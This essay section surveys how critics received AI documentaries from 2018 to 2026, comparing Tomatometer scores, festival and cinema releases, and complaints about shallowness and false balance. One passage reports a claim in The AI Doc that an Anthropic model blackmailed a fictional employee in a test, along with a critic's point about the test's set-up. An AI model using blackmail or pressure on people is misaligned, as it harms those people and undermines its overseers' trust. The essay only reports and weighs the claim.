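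Wheeler's criticism is fair, though he may have picked the wrong examples. Pooley could have left merging with machines for another film. If she did leave out the reasons behind the disagreement about danger, that was a more serious omission, because viewers would have had little to judge by except Dullea's voice and how confident each expert sounded.

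## How other AI documentaries were reviewed, 2018 to 2026

Wheeler complained that Pooley covered some subjects too briefly. Reviewers had made the same complaint about earlier AI documentaries, and they were still making it in 2026.

### General films about AI, 2018 to 2020

In *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), the American director Chris Paine covers robotic surgery, driverless cars, lost jobs and machines that might escape human control. The film ran at a New York cinema in August 2018 and was later available to stream. On 13 May 2026 it had 13 critics' reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, nine of them favourable, and a Tomatometer of 69%. Ken Jaworowski of the *New York Times* found the film "sleek and engaging". Daphne Howland of the *Village Voice* thought it went no deeper than the Sunday papers.

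In *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, MaryAnn Johanson writes that Paine seems to conflate the danger of machines surpassing people with the danger of companies and political campaigns abusing personal data. The two are connected, since AI learns from data and could use it to manipulate people, but Johanson thinks Paine never makes the connection clear. He also leaves out the people already working on solutions.

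Elon Musk warns in the film that "we have five years", which Johanson takes to mean five years until the singularity. The typical forecast in the late-2019 survey of researchers was decades later, so Musk's date was alarmist for its time. Neither full review of Pooley's film mentions a prediction as specific.

*More Human Than Human* (2018), by Tommy Pallotta and Femke Wolting, is about an attempt to build a robot clever enough to direct a film. The first reviews appeared in March 2018, eleven months before the streaming release, so the film probably played at festivals first. As of 12 January 2026, its Rotten Tomatoes score was 86% from seven reviews. John DeFore of the *Hollywood Reporter* called it a "mixed bag" and compared it to skimming a year's worth of magazine articles. John Fink of The Film Stage agreed that it only scratches the surface, but thought that was "exciting enough".

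The Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei made *iHuman* (2019), about how governments and companies use AI for surveillance and control. Her interviewees include Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell, who are also in Pooley's film. It premiered in November 2019 at Amsterdam's documentary festival and showed in the 2020 online edition of Hot Docs, the Canadian documentary festival. On 16 April 2026, its Rotten Tomatoes page had only five reviews and no Tomatometer score. Cath Clarke of the *Guardian* gave the film three stars out of five and admired the range of the interviews. Ferrell (2020) gave it 3.5 out of 5 but thought Hessen Schei had taken on too much, and some sections felt superficial. Ferrell still recommends it as a starting point, as Sanzel does Pooley's film.

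*Machine* is easily confused with Pooley's film, because both are general documentaries about AI that New Zealanders could read about or rent in 2020. A search for a New Zealand review of Pooley's film may well turn up RNZ's review of *Machine*. That review begins with the Terminator and describes experts who don't always agree. But *Machine* opens with a quotation from the computing pioneer Alan Turing, shows a Chinese master of the board game Go losing to a computer, and covers chatbots that people build from the emails and texts of someone they know. RNZ's reviewer thought it had something for both enthusiasts and sceptics, and was encouraged by how much thought the interviewees were giving the subject.

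### *Coded Bias* and present harms

Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* (2020) is about harm that AI was already doing. Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovers that facial recognition software doesn't detect her face until she puts on a white mask. Kantayya then examines biased software in hiring, housing, credit, health care and policing. The film premiered at the Sundance Film Festival in January 2020. A small release that November earned about $10,000, and the film reached Netflix in April 2021. Rotten Tomatoes has collected 52 reviews, all favourable, with an average rating of 7.9 out of 10.

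One reason for the difference may be that Kantayya could film her evidence. Viewers can watch the software miss a face and then detect a mask, and other researchers can repeat the test. Nobody can film AGI, so Pooley had to use predictions, old films and BabyX, and her viewers had to decide which expert to believe.

Kantayya also had a main character, which gives a film a story whatever its subject, so the focus on present harms may not be the only reason for the praise. *Coded Bias* still drew some of the usual criticism. Ashley Sosa of *Video Librarian* gave it 2.5 out of 5 and noted that it has little technical detail, which could be good or bad depending on the viewer.

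The reviews of *Coded Bias* suggest that a documentary about AI is more convincing when the director can show the harm happening. That doesn't mean present harms matter more than the risks of AGI. A serious danger can be hard to film, and human extinction would be far worse than a biased hiring system even if it is much less likely.

### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026), by the Canadian directors Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, is closest to Pooley's film in subject. Universal distributed both films in many countries, and its subsidiary Focus Features released *The AI Doc* in American cinemas. In the film, Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, is expecting his first child and asks experts what kind of world the child will live in. Silverstein (2026), in *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an article for Sundance's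 own website, counts more than 40 interviewees. They include the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The film premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026, opened in cinemas on 27 March and began streaming on 14 April. It was on Netflix by October. Richard (2026), who watched it there, found it "a little disappointing" in a blog post from Sydney, *Apocaloptimism, is that even a word?*

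Most critics liked *The AI Doc*. Its Tomatometer score on Rotten Tomatoes was 89% from 53 reviews on 3 June 2026 and 86% from 57 by 21 October, so the number of unfavourable reviews had risen from six to eight. Rotten Tomatoes calls the film a "balanced inquiry" in its summary. However, the Tomatometer counts mild approval the same as enthusiasm. Metacritic gave the film 65 out of 100 from ten reviews.

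Brian Tallerico's favourable review for RogerEbert.com, *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026), said people need to talk more often about how they use AI, which was Pooley's aim too. Engadget found little new in the film in *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future*, but later recommended it to anyone anxious about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave the strongest praise, calling the film "brilliant" in *Movie Review*. Mowshowitz thought Roher became frightened for simplified versions of the right reasons, then was "somewhat fooled" when he went looking for optimism.

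The main objections are about balance. Roher first interviews "doomers", who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and then "boosters", who expect it to bring abundance. TheWrap's *'The AI Doc' Review* (2026) calls the result an "unproductive both-sides documentary". Its reviewer complains that Roher lets company heads speak at length without addressing their conflict of interest, since they profit if people adopt AI quickly. Roher also orders the interviews from despair to hope and ends by finding fault with both sides, so viewers may take that as the lesson.

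This is a good objection. Treating Altman the same as an independent researcher is balanced only in that both get to speak. To decide whom to believe, viewers need to know what each speaker stands to gain.

In *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists*, a review for The Verge, Charles Pulliam-Moore (2026) argues that doomers help the AI companies too, because their predictions of an apocalypse advertise AI by making it seem immensely powerful. (Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible.) On this view, the first half of the film is a long advertisement, even when the speakers are terrified. Pulliam-Moore prefers the later part, where journalists and whistleblowers explain how companies train their systems and rely on badly paid workers to prepare the data, but Roher hurries through it.

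Pulliam-Moore may be right about the effect of such warnings, but a company can profit just as easily from a warning that is true. Roher would have had to examine the doomers' arguments to find out whether they are exaggerating. Pulliam-Moore's complaint that Roher offers little resistance is therefore stronger than the complaint that the doomers' fears are good publicity.

Muldowney and Bender (2026) go further in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, calling Roher's film "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". Emily Bender, a linguist and prominent critic of claims about AI, appears in the film. She and Decca Muldowney say that Roher lets false claims pass, such as one that AI can make images "from scratch", when image generators depend on huge collections of existing pictures. They also say he blurs the difference between existing products and machines that doomers and boosters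 only imagine.

Their case can be taken further. Doomers and boosters disagree about whether AGI will be good or bad, but they agree that it is coming and will be enormously powerful. If a film treats them as the two ends of the debate, someone who rejects that shared assumption doesn't fit anywhere between them. She may look like a moderate when she actually thinks both sides are wrong about the technology.

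Roher's film does include such critics. Bender is in it, as are Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji, who both appeared in *Coded Bias*. But he introduces a third group as people who can help him steer between the two extremes. Muldowney and Bender noticed that many of the clips in this part come from interviews already used earlier, so the editing partly creates his apparent progress from one group to the next. Bender isn't a neutral reviewer, since she was unhappy with how Roher used her contribution, but viewers can check this point themselves.

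In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the film favours the doomers. The film ends with a call to action from Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. Roher presents Harris as standing between the camps, although the center had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. Viewers should have been told about this funding and about the company heads' interests.

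Weiss-Blatt's fact-checking is more mixed. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, says an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting this result. Both accounts could be true, because designing a situation that makes blackmail likely is different from training a model to do it. But the set-up greatly affects how worried a viewer should be, and Silverstein's account of the film repeats the blackmail story without mentioning it.

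The film also includes a claim that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt responds by listing consumer, employment and other laws that cover AI. Most of them govern how companies use AI, so the list leaves open how heavily its development is regulated. Weiss-Blatt also disputes a warning in the film that data centers could leave people without drinking water, which shows that critics of present harms can be accused of alarmism too.

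These reviewers disagree about who benefits from the film, but they all think Roher should have challenged his interviewees more. Screen Daily likewise found that some of the optimists deliver a "facile sales pitch". Pooley also challenged her interviewees too little in their separate interviews.

### The filmmakers' reply

Roher has defended his approach without answering any particular critic. In Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*, he describes the film as a "first date" with AI for people who, like him, didn't understand what everyone was talking about. He says an "apocaloptimist" refuses to choose between the end of the world and unqualified optimism. Tyrell told TheWrap that many people would lose interest in 90 minutes of talking heads, so the directors used animation and Roher's family life.

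This explains the simple questions and the scenes at home, but not why Roher let people with money at stake go unchallenged, since a beginner needs more help than an expert to question them. He was evidently less trusting than he seems on screen. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he says he found Altman's views on the release of AI "insufficient", a judgement that would have been useful in the film.

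TheWrap and Pulliam-Moore both complain that the directors ignore AI's effect on filmmaking. The directors do discuss it in POV Magazine's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, where Roher predicts fewer jobs for writers, cinematographers and directors, and Tyrell says they avoided AI in the animation because they wanted the film to look handmade.

TheWrap also thought the film was already out of date. Lindsey Bahr of the Associated Press wrote that it took almost three years to reach audiences, and Bui reports in *Could AI Make This Documentary?* that the directors struggled with how to keep it current. Roher admits in the film that his interviews will seem dated by the time people see them.

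Neither director mentions Pooley's film in the interviews with Engadget, Toronto Life and POV Magazine. The reviews by TheWrap, Pulliam-Moore, Muldowney and Bender, and Weiss-Blatt don't mention it either. Both films use clips from *The Terminator* and set hopeful experts against frightened ones, but these choices are too obvious to be evidence of influence.

### Two more films of 2026

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine* premiered at Sundance the day before *The AI Doc*. Veatch traces AI back to the early history of statistics and its links with eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. She also covers environmental damage and working conditions in the AI industry. By March 2026 the film had a Tomatometer score of 79% from 14 reviews, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Ghost in the Machine (2026 film)*. One changed review would move that score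 by seven points, so it doesn't show that critics liked the film less than *The AI Doc*.

TheWrap's *'Ghost in the Machine' Review* (2026) compares Veatch's film to a Molotov cocktail and calls it "necessary". ScreenAnarchy's *Sundance 2026 Review* (2026) recommends it as a primer but finds it "by turns exhaustive and exhausting". InSession Film's *'Ghost in the Machine' is Already Behind the Times* (2026) calls the film out of date in its headline, a criticism TheWrap also made of Roher and Tyrell's. Muldowney and Bender, who much prefer Veatch's film, reply that history doesn't become outdated when companies start marketing something new. That reply works for the chapters on eugenics, but less well for Veatch's claims about what current systems can do.

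Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* is a British film about the people who created modern AI, including Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton. It had its world premiere in New York in June 2026. On its page for the film, the Tribeca Festival asks whether AI will "save humanity or destroy it", much as Universal did when marketing Pooley's film six years earlier. TheWrap's reviewer (2026) calls Holt's film enlightening and ominous, and suggests that the people who made AI may be scarier than AI itself. Hell Gate's reviewer, in *A New AI Documentary Wonders*, thinks Holt set out to frighten the audience and succeeded.

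### Why reviewers keep finding these films shallow

The complaints may come from the format, because a director who fits dozens of experts and most of a large subject into about 90 minutes can't explain much. Johanson thought Paine's material could fill a television series, and Ferrell thought *iHuman* could have run well over two hours. TheWrap compared *The AI Doc* to study notes for a whole library.

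But the number of experts can't be the full explanation. Veatch interviewed about three dozen people for a 110-minute film, or roughly three minutes each. Pooley's 22 interviewees had a little under four minutes each, and Roher's 40 had about two and a half. Muldowney and Bender still found Veatch's film, *Ghost in the Machine*, well researched, with time to take in what the speakers say. Bender is in that film too, but TheWrap also praised it as a comprehensive essay.

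Veatch uses her experts to build one argument, so each speaker can add to what came before. Pooley and Roher use theirs to show a range of opinion, so their films have to keep starting again. This is an inference from a few reviews, and a film with one argument may leave out good objections to it. Reviewers might also call documentaries on any big subject shallow, and checking that would require reviews of films about, say, climate change or medicine.

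### Festivals, cinemas and the number of reviews

Another possible reason Pooley's film got few reviews is that it had no known festival or cinema run. The table shows the films with a known number of Rotten Tomatoes reviews.

| Film | Route to viewers | Reviews | Tomatometer | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) | New York cinema, streaming | 13 | 69% | 13 May 2026 |
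| *More Human Than Human* (2018) | Probably festivals, then streaming | 7 | 86% | 12 January 2026 |
| *iHuman* (2019) | Festivals | 5 | None | 16 April 2026 |
| *Coded Bias* (2020) | Sundance, limited release, Netflix | 52 | 100% | Undated |
| *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (2020) | Digital release | 0 | None | 2026 |
| *The AI Doc* (2026) | Sundance, cinemas, streaming | 57 | 86% | 21 October 2026 |
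| *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) | Sundance | 14 | 79% | March 2026 |

The best evidence for this explanation is *Do You Trust This Computer?*. Some people could see it by 9 April 2018, when a viewer reviewed it on Rotten Tomatoes, but the six critics' reviews shown on its page all date from 15 to 23 August, around the time of its New York run. Critics seem to have paid more attention once it was in a cinema, though the film was presumably much the same.

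*iHuman* suggests that festival screenings alone don't lead to many reviews. It played at two of the best-known documentary festivals, but Rotten Tomatoes collected only five reviews of it. Those five don't include Ferrell's review or one that Screen Daily published from Amsterdam, but even seven is far fewer than the 52 for *Coded Bias*.

A cinema release therefore probably helps more than a festival screening, though the films differ in too many other ways to be sure. *The AI Doc* had an Oscar-winning director and famous interviewees, and it came out when far more people were using AI than in 2020. Distributors also tend to put films in cinemas when they expect critics and audiences to notice them. If Universal had already planned to release Pooley's film only online, the company may have expected little attention from the start.
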